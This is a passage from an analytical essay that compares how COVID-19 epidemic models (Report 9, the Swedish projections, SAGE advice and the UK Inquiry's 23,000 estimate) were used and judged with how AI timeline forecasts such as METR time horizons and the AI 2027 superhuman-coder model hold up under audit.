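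MLO's *Sweden saw more COVID-19 deaths than countries with stringent interventions* reports researchers' suggestion that Swedish hospitals had considered patients' chances of recovery when deciding whom to admit to intensive care. If so, recorded use would understate the need for intensive care, but hardly by a factor of 40.

In July, two of the modellers, Kamerlin and Kasson (2020), returned to the Swedish epidemic in *Managing Coronavirus Disease 2019 Spread With Voluntary Public Health Measures*. They concluded that mild rules and voluntary caution together had achieved much the same as a late strict lockdown, though with more deaths than early strict control. Uppsala University's *Voluntary measures to prevent Coronavirus infection were very effective* (2020) attributed a change in the course of the pandemic in Sweden to individual efforts.

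Voluntary caution is a good explanation, because the April model included almost none. In that model, healthy people under 70 continued to work and meet others as before, and students had 25% more contacts in the community. The compartmental model, which used a different method, also supports this explanation. It projected that without distancing, demand for intensive care would reach about 20 times capacity.

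Extra caution after the projection cannot explain the whole error. Gardner and colleagues also simulated a strict policy starting on 10 April, which closed schools and non-essential businesses and cut community contacts by 75%, with 90% of people complying. In that simulation, deaths fell only to about a third, roughly 32,000, and patients still needed at least ten times the normal intensive care capacity. The simulated epidemic was already too large by 10 April for any such policy to stop it in time.

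The likely reason is the calibration period. One version of the model reproduced the growth in Swedish deaths between 21 March and 6 April, and the other used a European doubling time of three days. People who die usually caught the virus about three weeks earlier, so the Swedish deaths mainly showed how fast it spread in early and mid-March. The model kept applying that growth rate even if people then became more careful. Over the 20 days from 21 March to 10 April, infections grow 16-fold if they double every five days and about 100-fold if they double every three.

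Voluntary caution therefore explains the result best if much of that caution came in March. This explanation does not settle whether Sweden chose well. Tegnell, Bessö and colleagues (2023) argue in *Implementation of a broad public health approach to COVID-19 in Sweden* that recommendations limited illness and death about as well as strict laws did in comparable countries, but most of these researchers worked for the agency that issued the recommendations. Kamerlin and Kasson's comparison with early strict control is less favourable to Sweden's approach.

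### Projections that change behaviour

People may also have become careful because they had seen the projections. Philosophers call a model "performative" if it changes the thing it represents. In *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) argue that Report 9 changed the epidemic by influencing scientific advisers, ministers and perhaps the public directly, though they consider the influence on the public the most speculative of the three.

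If ministers respond to a projection by choosing a different policy, the table's row for that policy applies, and the projections remain as good as they were. But if alarming projections make people more careful under every policy than the modellers assumed, all the rows are wrong. The effect of distancing on contacts was one of the three most influential inputs in CovidSim, and it could change when people read the model's results.

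A simple example shows why accuracy and usefulness can then conflict. Suppose 100,000 people would die if nobody heard a forecast, and every 10 deaths in a published forecast frighten people enough to prevent 6. If the published figure is X, the toll is

D = 100,000 − 0.6·X

A forecaster who publishes a figure of 100,000 deaths looks foolish when only 40,000 people die. To be right, the forecaster must publish the number that will match the deaths after people react to it, which is 62,500, but then 22,500 more people die than after the inaccurate forecast. Modellers can escape this dilemma by publishing both conditional results, 100,000 deaths if people don't react and a lower number if they do, but they need to know how people will react. Van Basshuysen and colleagues point out that such reactions are poorly understood and change as people tire of restrictions.

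They compare the modeller to a doctor who tells a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years unless he stops smoking and drinking and exercises more. If the patient changes his habits and lives, nobody calls the doctor incompetent. They conclude that we should judge epidemic models partly by their effects. *Performative paternalism* (2025) interprets them as saying that such influence can be a purpose of modelling in its own right. But they write that "there should be no wishful modelling", and they reject building a model to produce a desired reaction, which in the example above would mean publishing 100,000 because it frightens people more. They allow judgements about a model's effects only after the model is built.

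The analogy helps less in judging whether a warning was correct. The doctor's claim is based on records of many other patients, including those who went on smoking. Modellers had no such records for COVID-19 in March 2020, so the warning could not be shown to be right just because Britain had fewer than half a million deaths in its first wave.

### When "the warning worked" is a fair defence

When fewer people die than a scenario projected, modellers can say that people heeded the warning and changed their behaviour. Without further detail, this defence means that no death toll could count as evidence against the model, because a high toll would also be taken as confirming it. Researchers can check the defence once it specifies who changed their behaviour, when and by how much.

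The easiest thing to check is whether a projection appeared early enough to change the outcome. The British government abandoned mitigation on the day Report 9 appeared and adopted most of the recommended measures within days, early enough to affect most of the deaths that the report had projected. Gardner and colleagues posted their paper on 15 April, and their model projected that half of Sweden's susceptible population would catch the virus by 27 April at the latest. By the model's account, the epidemic was already too far advanced for the paper's readers to prevent it. Earlier warnings, including Report 9, may have influenced Swedes in March, but so may the news from Italy. Van Basshuysen and colleagues accept that it can be hard to tell whether people reacted to a model or to other information, such as the current number of infections.

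Modellers need evidence from outside the model to judge how strongly people reacted. When Keeling and colleagues estimated caution by fitting their model to the epidemic, the estimate could also reflect other errors, such as a wrong value for vaccine protection. They therefore compared it with Google's records of people's movements. The two agreed closely for workplaces and public transport in London and less well in North West England. Without such a check, modellers could explain any overestimate by saying that people were more careful than assumed.

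Report 9 projected 510,000 deaths under conditions that the British measures then removed, so its suppression scenarios are the relevant ones to compare with events. When researchers reran CovidSim, those scenarios matched the recorded deaths poorly. The change of policy can therefore defend the projection of 510,000 deaths, but it does not explain the poor match of the suppression scenarios.

Gardner and colleagues were among the few who described in advance what would count against their model. They wrote that substantial errors in the Swedish data or in the current understanding of the disease would "become evident as a divergence" between the model and events, and that the model's predictive value would become much clearer within two weeks. The divergence appeared, but they had not listed voluntary behaviour among its possible causes. That later explanation is probably correct, but it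 revises their model rather than vindicating the April projection.

Overestimates can also make later warnings less persuasive. In September 2020, SAGE called for a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown, based partly on new projections, and the government declined. Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggest that the controversy over Imperial's projections may have contributed to that reluctance.

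## What official records show about the use of the models

Arguments about Report 9's influence on the British government long relied mainly on the order of events, because few outsiders had seen the advice ministers received. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has since published many of the papers, minutes and witness statements. Alarming projections had reached advisers well before the lockdown of 23 March 2020, but the advice overstated how much time ministers had to act.

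### Which numbers reached whom

As early as January, advisers could have worked out that the virus might kill half a million people. NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, summarises the evidence of a modeller who read a report from Wuhan's health authority that month. His initial analysis, based on R0, suggested that half of the UK population would catch the virus in a year or so and that total mortality would at least double. About 600,000 people die in the UK in a normal year, so this implied at least 600,000 extra deaths, more than Report 9 did. He shared his concerns with Ferguson and Jeremy Farrar, then director of the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity.

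| Date in 2020 | Who had the figure | Figure or advice |
|---|---|---|
| January | A modeller in touch with Ferguson and Farrar | Half the population infected, mortality at least doubled |
| 2 March | SAGE's modellers | 488,000 deaths in a reasonable worst case |
| 3 March | SAGE | 570,000 deaths in England without measures |
| Mid-March | The Prime Minister's staff | More than 100,000 people dying in hospital corridors |
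| 16 March | Ministers and the public | 510,000 deaths without measures, about 250,000 with the best temporary package |
| 18 March | Ministers | London's intensive care units full in two to three weeks |
| 23 March | SAGE | A doubling time of about three days |

In its *Consensus statement on 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19)*, dated 2 March 2020, SPI-M-O stated that sustained transmission in the UK was likely. At that stage, officials used the largest projected death tolls as a worst case for planning. A planning paper among the exhibits of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry estimated that, in the worst case, England would be short of 780,000 hospital beds. The NHS had about 100,000 beds in total and could free about 30,000 of them. With two interventions in place, the shortage would still be 328,000. Officials with this paper could see, even without Report 9's higher estimate of critical care demand,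 that hospitals would be overwhelmed.

The projected death toll probably seemed more likely to officials after 16 March. Officials who regard a toll as a worst case can believe that the real epidemic will be milder and keep their strategy. That became harder once Report 9 presented nearly the same toll as the expected result of doing nothing.

The meaning of "reasonable worst case" also changed within the month. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the Inquiry's report on political decisions, defines the term as the worst that could realistically happen without countermeasures. The figure of 488,000 deaths fits this definition. But a later version, the UK government's *Planning assumptions for the UK RWC scenario*, assumes six months of restrictions from 17 March with poor compliance. An official who compared the two death tolls without reading the assumptions could have concluded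 that the virus had become less dangerous.

### The error about speed

Imperial had started its simulated epidemic with infections doubling every five days. SAGE's minutes record the change to a doubling time of about three days on 23 March, the day of the lockdown. Two days later, Imperial College London's *Planning scenarios for the next 6 months* (2020) used R0 values of 2.8 and 3.2, both higher than any in Report 9. The modellers found that 2.8 best matched the growth in deaths and occupied intensive care beds over the previous nine days.

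Those deaths mostly came from infections in late February and early March, so the virus had been spreading quickly for weeks before the data made it obvious. More testing could have revealed this sooner. Pym, the BBC's health editor, reports that the Inquiry found that containment had failed by 12 March, but that scientists did not advise a change because they did not know how widely the virus was spreading. The Inquiry also criticised Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, for thinking it best to wait until the World Health Organization accepted that there was a pandemic, a judgement that a better model would not have corrected.

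On 18 March, ministers met in COBR, the government's emergency committee. An exhibit from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) records that Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, expected London's intensive care units to fill up in two to three weeks without further interventions. He added that London might exceed its capacity even with more social distancing. If his estimate assumed a five-day doubling time, a three-day doubling time would have shortened it to between 8 and 13 days.

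According to advice quoted in the same exhibit, there was no time to wait for epidemiological data before intensive care ran out. The advice was to check how well people were following the existing measures, which officials could find out sooner. This was sensible, but compliance data could not reveal an error in R0. If the virus spread faster than the model assumed, the epidemic could still grow even if people complied exactly as expected.

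### Did one model cause the lockdown?

The documents only partly support the popular account that Report 9 frightened the government into a lockdown. Rice and colleagues note that, "contrary to popular perception", Ferguson and colleagues had not specifically modelled the lockdown that followed. Imperial's paper of 25 March, published two days after the lockdown began, still did not make it the central scenario. In that scenario, distancing reduced workplace contacts by only 25%, compared with 50% in the scenario with good compliance.

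John Edmunds of LSHTM told the Inquiry that SPI-M-O had been slow to model lockdowns in detail because he was unsure whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. As a result, when ministers ordered a lockdown, they had no detailed modelling of what it would add to existing measures.

The Prime Minister's staff had also considered a lockdown, apparently shortly before Report 9 appeared. BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* describes photographs of whiteboards in Downing Street. One shows a graph of an unrestricted epidemic with the note "100,000+ people dying in corridors", and another note describes lockdown as a way to lower the rate and gain time.

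There is better evidence that Report 9 helped end mitigation, which the government abandoned on the day the report appeared. Imperial's modelling also influenced more than one government. Scottish officials initially scaled Imperial's UK model to Scotland, and Roger Halliday, then Scotland's chief statistician, thought this "good enough to support decisions on initial lockdown". Welsh officials took about 5% of UK estimates as figures for Wales, and Northern Ireland had no modelling capacity of its own at the start. The fact that all four governments locked down is therefore weak evidence that they reached that decision independently.

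The minutes of 18 March also show that modelling had a direct bearing on the decision about school closures. They record that modelling suggested closures would play an important role in keeping demand for intensive care within capacity. Relying on Imperial's model here was unfortunate, because it probably overestimated what closures achieve.

But a week passed between Report 9 and the lockdown. On 16 March the government asked people to reduce their contacts voluntarily, and it closed schools, pubs and restaurants by the end of that week. Ministers probably would not have tried these measures first if Report 9 alone had convinced them that a lockdown was necessary. The danger to London's hospitals and the faster growth of the epidemic better explain the lockdown order of 23 March.

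### What a scientific consensus gained and hid

SAGE's minutes were its official written advice, and its secretariat wrote them as a statement of consensus. According to Hallett, this practice followed a 2010 review of the swine flu response, which recommended giving governments a single, rounded statement of the science. The best argument for it came from Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, who said that if advisers offered the Prime Minister several opinions, he would ask which one to follow, and his decision would then depend on one person's view.

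A consensus also protected ministers from unusual results that depended on one group's assumptions, such as the Oxford scenario in which 68% of the country had already caught the virus. Graham Medley, a co-chair of SPI-M-O, estimated that reaching consensus added at most two days, and Hallett considered this worthwhile. That is probably right for most questions, but the delay mattered more in mid-March, because infections that double every three days grow by about 60% in two days. Ferguson told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that waiting for comparable estimates from several independent groups had sometimes delayed results with significant consequences for public health.

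Hallett found that SAGE's minutes left out minority opinions and only occasionally gave a level of confidence. Mark Woolhouse of SPI-M-O thought this gave policymakers "an overly limited set of options". Whitty replied that he and Vallance described the range of opinion when they briefed the Prime Minister, and that officials from government departments could listen to SAGE's debates. This helped people who attended, but anyone who had only the minutes could easily think all the experts agreed. Hallett was also unsure whether the officials felt able to challenge the minutes.

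Comparing several models could not reveal what all of them left out. NHS Providers reports evidence that none of SPI-M-O's early core models represented care homes or hospitals, because they came from influenza research, which focuses on schools. Leon Danon, another member of SPI-M-O, told the Inquiry that modellers from Imperial and LSHTM dominated the committee and that a broader group would have made its advice more robust.

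Poor communication with the government limited the options further. Vallance and Whitty passed SAGE's advice to ministers but did not report back what ministers said. This protected the scientists from political pressure but left them guessing what the government wanted. Modellers doubted that ministers would accept a lockdown, so they spent little time on it, which left ministers with little modelling to inform their decision.

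Hallett concluded that, on balance, the consensus approach had worked. For future emergencies, she wants the minutes to include the group's level of confidence, an explanation of the main uncertainties and a list of options. If they had been told that confidence in the doubling time was low, ministers could have realised on 18 March that London might have less than two weeks.

### What ministers understood and lacked

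Even clear advice would not always have helped. Hallett found that ministers failed to grasp the difference between a forecast and a scenario. In autumn 2020, the government used draft worst-case scenarios to argue publicly for a second lockdown, and newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers when events turned out differently. In his notes for July 2020, Vallance wrote that Boris Johnson had "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times", though he did not think Johnson was unique in this. Johnson may therefore not have seen in March why a change in the doubling time from five days to three was so urgent.

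Ministers also had no economic modelling comparable to the epidemic projections. SAGE's remit covered only scientific matters, and Scotland's advisory group had no direct expertise in health economics or ethics. The Inquiry, in its press release on the report, reprinted in NEN's *COVID verdict*, criticised governments for not scrutinising the economic impact seriously enough.

An economic model would have faced some of the same difficulties. Frightened people stop going to restaurants whether or not the government closes them, so a modeller who ignores voluntary caution will overstate both the deaths a lockdown prevents and the income it destroys. Someone would also have had to rank the government's aims before anyone could find an optimal policy, because, as Rice and colleagues point out, the best strategy for reducing deaths differs from the best one for protecting intensive care or reducing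 cases.

### The estimate of 23,000 avoidable deaths

Hallett published her report on 20 November 2025. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) describes the four governments' response as often "too little, too late". Hallett concluded that the lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of what governments had done and failed to do.

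In the report's best-known finding, Hallett wrote that a mandatory lockdown on or just after 16 March, rather than on 23 March, would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000. Responding to concerns about these figures, Humpherson (2026), of the Office for Statistics Regulation, explained that the 48% came from Ferguson's evidence and a paper by Edward Knock and colleagues, and that the Inquiry calculated the 23,000 from it. Together, these figures imply a total of about 48,000 deaths.

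Knock and colleagues had fitted a transmission model to data from England and rerun it with the lockdown a week earlier. A rough calculation shows why that week matters so much to the result. If Rt under lockdown would have been the same on either date, later infections are proportional to the number of people infectious when the lockdown begins. Starting a week earlier therefore divides the toll by roughly the factor by which infections grew during that week.

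| Growth in infections, 16 to 23 March | Reduction in deaths | Deaths avoided out of 48,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4-fold (doubling every four days) | 70% | 34,000 |
| 1.92-fold | 48% | 23,000 |
| 1.3-fold | 23% | 11,000 |
| None | 0% | 0 |

By this calculation, a reduction of 48% means that infections almost doubled in the week. With a doubling time of about four days, which Ferguson now considers likely for mid-March, they would have more than tripled. The estimate therefore seems to allow for some slowing after the voluntary measures of 16 March, and Humpherson had confirmed with Ferguson that it did. Connah (2026), replying for the Inquiry, wrote that the paper had not made this clear and that the point did not change the Inquiry's position.

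The size of that slowing is uncertain, because changes only a few days apart are hard to tell apart in data on hospital admissions and deaths. If infections grew by just 30% that week, an earlier lockdown would have prevented about 11,000 deaths, less than half the Inquiry's figure.

Critics objected both to the number and to its presentation. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson argued that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as historical fact. They were right about the presentation. Hallett wrote in her executive summary that "modelling has established" the reduction, although a model can only estimate what would have happened under its assumptions. The summary left out this uncertainty, even though the Inquiry wanted SAGE to state uncertainty more clearly. Connah accepted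 that the Inquiry had not sufficiently expressed the uncertainty, but maintained that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives, citing "the consensus of the evidence".

UnHerd (2025) objected more broadly that a reduction of almost half was not credible when compared with a meta-analysis of lockdowns' effect on mortality. The comparison is imperfect because the meta-analysis averages lockdowns in many places, which began at different stages of an epidemic, and a week's difference in timing matters most while infections are growing quickly. But UnHerd was right to ask how much the legal order added to what people were already doing.

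According to BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*, the Inquiry also concluded that Britain might have avoided a lockdown altogether if voluntary measures had begun before 16 March. Both findings can be true, since measures that slow an epidemic achieve more when few people are infected. However, the more effective the voluntary measures were, the fewer deaths a mandatory order on 16 March could have prevented.

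The UK government (2026) responded to the report on 25 March 2026 and published a new pandemic strategy the same day. In *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*, it promised services for large-scale testing and a review of the data needed for decisions. These plans could help prevent a repeat of the error about the epidemic's speed, which came more from missing data than from the models' equations. In September, the Department of Health and Social Care published its response on healthcare systems, *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 3 report* (2026).

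### Were leaders justified in acting on the models?

In 2020 the philosophers Eric Winsberg, Jason Brennan and Chris Surprenant argued that leaders had violated their epistemic duty to have good enough evidence before acting. Their premise is that a government needs strong evidence before it severely restricts people's liberty, and that it bears the burden of proof. They argue that the evidence in early 2020 fell short because the models relied on poor data and doubtful assumptions, and leaders knew too little about the harm the restrictions would do.

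The critics' case is strong on the costs, and on the effects of individual measures, which modellers had largely guessed. It is weaker on the danger of the virus, because the projection of hundreds of thousands of deaths did not depend on doubtful details of the models. The burden of proof is also a problem for them, because mitigation was a policy too, with a projected toll of about 250,000 deaths, and the evidence that it justified that toll was no better. If every option had to meet their standard, ministers might have had none to choose from in March. Their argument is stronger for May, when governments had had time to gather better data and were still deciding which restrictions to keep.

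Philippe van Basshuysen and Lucie White replied in 2021 that Winsberg, Brennan and Surprenant had underestimated what scientists knew at the time and had given a misleading account of the models. If they were right, the charge that leaders acted on inadequate evidence loses much of its support. But this does not show that the evidence was adequate, and van Basshuysen and White themselves thought nobody had yet given a convincing answer about whether lockdowns were justified. Their reply is least helpful on the decision of 23 March, when ministers had to choose between a lockdown and more time for the voluntary measures, because modellers had hardly studied that choice.

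Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks scientific advisers should normally describe the policy options without recommending one, because voters can remove ministers but not scientists. He would allow recommendations in a grave emergency. He thinks SAGE's main mistake was relying too heavily on one set of worst-case assumptions. The 488,000 figure supports his view, since officials were still treating that death toll as a worst case when Ferguson already thought the fatality ratio behind it was likely.

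The exception for emergencies is the weakest part of Birch's position. Someone has to decide when an emergency is grave enough to qualify, and the most alarmed advisers will be the quickest to decide that it is. A recommendation also requires a judgement about economic and social harm, which SAGE had neither the remit nor the models to make. Yet advisers can influence a decision even if they recommend nothing. SPI-M-O's modellers made it harder for ministers to choose lockdown by leaving it out of most of their detailed work in early March.

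## How well forecasting models of AI pass the same tests

Some models of AI risk forecast when AI systems will be able to do a skilled person's work, and so how long governments and companies have to prepare. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used these measurements to predict when AI could take over programming. Critics and the forecasters have since audited the code, varied the inputs and fitted different curves to the same data.

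### From task lengths to a date

METR gives each AI system a time horizon, the length of task that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The length is the time a skilled person needs. The suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, which take people between one second and more than 20 hours. Each system typically attempts each task eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In this curve, the chance of success at a task of length t is

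p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the method's main authors, corrects the misreading that a two-hour horizon means a system can work alone for two hours.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks. The story is a scenario, but the project also published a forecast of when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task its best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the forecast's two methods works as follows:

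1. It starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025.
2. It assumes that the horizon first doubles in 4.5 months. After that, the doubling time either stays constant or falls by 10% with each doubling.
3. It finds when the horizon reaches the level of a superhuman coder, and adds some months for the system to become cheap and fast. Eli Lifland set this level at ten years of human work, and Nikola Jurkovic at a month and a half.
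4. It brings the date forward because AI systems will speed up AI research along the way.

A program repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn from ranges that the forecasters chose. With Lifland's inputs, the median date was August 2027. The program does not estimate the probability of disaster. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland also discussed whether such a system would harm anyone.

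### An audit that doubled the wait

The AI Futures Project, unlike Imperial in March 2020, released its code and offered to pay people who found mistakes. In June 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist writing as titotal, examined the roughly 300 lines of code and the accompanying description.

The most consequential bug was in the fourth step. The program multiplies the speed of AI research by a factor that rises from 1.1 at the start to about 8.5 when superhuman coders arrive. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a factor of 1.87 at the halfway point. The program instead interpolated the whole factor, which gives 3.06. titotal exposed the problem by running the calculation backwards to 2022, which gave a factor of about 0.6, as if AI tools had slowed research down. Jurkovic himself thought they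 had sped it up by 3% to 30%.

Fixing this bug delayed the median by nine months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The project then made further corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few small improvements of its own, which moved the median to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The project paid both critics $500.

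The AI Futures Project considers such changes normal in a young field, but these roughly doubled the forecast wait for superhuman coders, from 28 months after publication to 55. That is a far larger change than any the audits of the epidemic code found. The weaker conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, still held, with a probability of 30%.

The audit also found that the description did not always match the program. The second forecasting method starts from the date when AI systems perform as well as the best human on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The project showed a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but the program used dates the forecasters had entered themselves. titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word because the dates appeared in a table. Lifland replied that the curve had informed the forecasters' judgement,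 and the project clarified the text.

A more public problem was a graph the project had circulated, whose curve ran through past time horizons and on towards 2027. The forecasting program had not produced this curve, which also had its own bug. The project apologised but argued that the mistake had understated its case. The curve rose faster in 2025 than the program's central projection, so new AI systems would have looked more impressive next to the real projection. This is correct, but anyone who compared new results with the graph was not testing the forecast.

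titotal and the AI 2027 authors disagree most about what such a model is good for. titotal wants a model to have a strong theoretical basis or a good record against data before anyone bases life decisions on it. The authors answer that people cannot avoid assuming something about AI, since even someone who enters law school assumes the degree will still be worth having. They think "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the challenge but argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

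The authors' argument works only if the modelling can change their minds. One reader of the critique doubted this, writing that forecasters who pick sensitive parameters by feel "might as well draw the graph by hand". Lifland conceded that he had probably tuned the inputs to his beliefs to some extent. But there is some evidence that the modelling can change their minds. In February 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, moved his median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from 2027 to 2028. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* quotes a statement in which he gave the second method as his main reason, though he suspected that other events had shaped his intuitions.

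### The starting point and the speed

A forecast of this kind depends on how fast horizons are growing, and estimates of that rate vary with the years of data used. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196.5 days for data since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the estimate since 2023, but none for the estimate since 2024.

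The longest horizon METR had measured by 20 March 2026 was 12 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings away. Those doublings would take about 340 days at the fastest rate and about 750 at the slowest, which puts the forecast in either early 2027 or spring 2028. Which date is more likely depends on whether the recent speed lasts. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that it won't, because it links the faster growth to rising spending on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. That spending cannot keep growing so fast once it makes up a large share of the total.

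The 12-hour figure is also uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported a mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%, then tested other choices in the analysis. The table shows some of the results for Opus 4.6 and the number of days to a one-month horizon calculated from each.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | Days at the fastest rate | Days at the slowest rate |
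|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12 h | 340 | 750 |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 h | 370 | 830 |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 390 | 870 |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 400 | 890 |
| Private tasks only, and adjusted for errors | 5 h 20 min | 440 | 980 |

In the second row, oddly, improving the system's record on easy tasks shortens its horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that should be trivial, and METR's curve can fit these failures only by becoming flatter. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

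The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from five public RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of them, where the previous version of Opus never had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, so the improvement is probably real. Still, this shows that a few tasks can make a large difference near the top of the range.

The adjustment for task lengths is a rough estimate. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the lengths of the rest. According to METR's analysis, four in five estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The lengths of the longest tasks in the suite are therefore likely to be overestimates, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated.

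Halving the starting horizon delays the forecast by only one doubling time. The choice between the two growth rates matters much more, as the growth rate did for the time left to act in March 2020. But the table understates the effect of errors in task lengths, because it leaves the growth rates unchanged. These errors had little effect on the measured horizons of systems before Opus 4.5, so correcting them would lower only the end of the trend and reduce the estimate of recent growth.

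The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the AI systems had not changed. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the range that decided the 2025 results, one to four hours, contained only 14 tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR took its human completion times from a small, biased sample.

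METR's confidence intervals, often a factor of two in each direction, account for how results might vary with a different sample of similar tasks. They cannot be used to judge whether such tasks resemble a programmer's work at an AI company, and the *AI 2027* forecast depends on that resemblance.

### Growth that reaches infinity

The second step of that forecast contains its most unusual assumption. If the first doubling takes a time T and each later one takes 10% less, the total time for all of them is

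T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into ten times the first doubling time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whereas with a constant doubling time it never does. The table applies both rules to a starting horizon of 12 hours, with a first doubling time of 89 days.

| Horizon reached | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
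|---|---|---|
| One working month | 340 days | 290 days |
| Ten working years | 950 days | 600 days |
| Infinite | Never | 890 days |

The choice of rule changes the answer by almost a year for a horizon of ten years, which is Lifland's threshold. It matters less than the choice of data used to estimate the growth rate when the horizon is one month.

titotal pointed out that the date of infinity does not depend on the starting horizon at all. A Reddit user replaced the 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, and the program still gave a median of 2035. The authors replied that nobody should change the starting horizon alone. In their view, how quickly a horizon doubles depends on how capable AI already is, so a system with a tiny horizon would also have a much longer doubling time. This is consistent, but it makes the present doubling time crucial, and METR's data leave that open by a factor of two.

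The size of the reduction in time from one doubling to the next matters as much. The original program used 10% in every run, and a later version varied it. Lifland afterwards estimated how much easier each doubling becomes, without looking at what his estimates implied for the forecast. Comparing tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks suggested a reduction of about 7%, and comparing weeks with years suggested about 30%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 64 months at 7% and after 15 months at 30%.

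The authors give two reasons to expect acceleration. The first, which METR's researchers had also put forward, is that an AI system at least as good as people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite horizon. If such a system ever exists, growth must at some point have been faster than exponential. titotal found an infinite horizon unreasonable, since even a thousand-year task would be an extraordinary achievement. The authors' answer is convincing on the definition, because the horizon compares AI with people and does not measure difficulty itself. But the argument does not show when the acceleration starts. The authors accept that growth could conceivably stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite.

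Their second reason is that long tasks depend mainly on planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. These skills carry over between long tasks better than specialised knowledge does, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 years should be easier than going from one minute to two. titotal thinks the opposite may hold for systems trained on examples, because there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones. titotal also asks what would cause the progress. With the original inputs, the horizon grows from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks, too short for computing power, data or staff to change much.

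Even without this kind of acceleration, the forecast is not slow. *The practical value of flawed models* describes setting the probability of such acceleration to about zero in the code because it looked suspicious. Lifland says that even then, with his other inputs, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 stays above 10%. One reason is that the fourth step speeds up every curve, including the supposedly exponential one. In the second method, leaving out the effect of AI on AI research delayed Lifland's original median by four years. Such an effect is plausible, but the forecasters estimated its strength largely by judgement, and it affects the date more than most of the inputs they took from data.

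### What the data can tell apart

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to METR's results up to December 2025. One was exponential, two accelerated and one levelled off, and all four fitted about equally well. The exponential and accelerating curves eventually pass a horizon of one month, while the one that levels off almost never does. Thomas Kwa of METR suggested that older data, going back to GPT-2 in 2019, would favour some curves over others. The author added that data, and the fits remained nearly as close.

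The same analysis found that tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty for AI. A task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. An "80% horizon" can therefore mean the length at which a system has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length, or the length at which it has an 80% chance on a task picked at random. The second horizon is shorter, by a factor of about ten, because the hardest tasks pull down the average success rate.

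titotal made a similar point with two curves of three parameters each. Both match the past closely, but one becomes infinite by 2030 and the other reaches only a few months by then. Antibody surveys could settle the dispute over the Oxford model because the infections had already happened, but no survey can measure how quickly AI will improve in 2028.

Later measurements can still help distinguish exponential growth from the *AI 2027* curve. Under exponential growth every doubling takes equally long, while under the *AI 2027* curve successive doublings should take 4.5 months, then 4.1, 3.6 and 3.3. If both curves start from a time horizon of 15 minutes, they are only about 20% apart after one year, far less than the uncertainty in a single measurement. After two years the horizon is 10 hours under exponential growth and 38 hours under the *AI 2027* curve, and after three years it is 64 hours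 and almost 10,000. The curves therefore become easy to tell apart at about the time METR's tasks, none of which is longer than 30 hours, become too short to measure the horizons.

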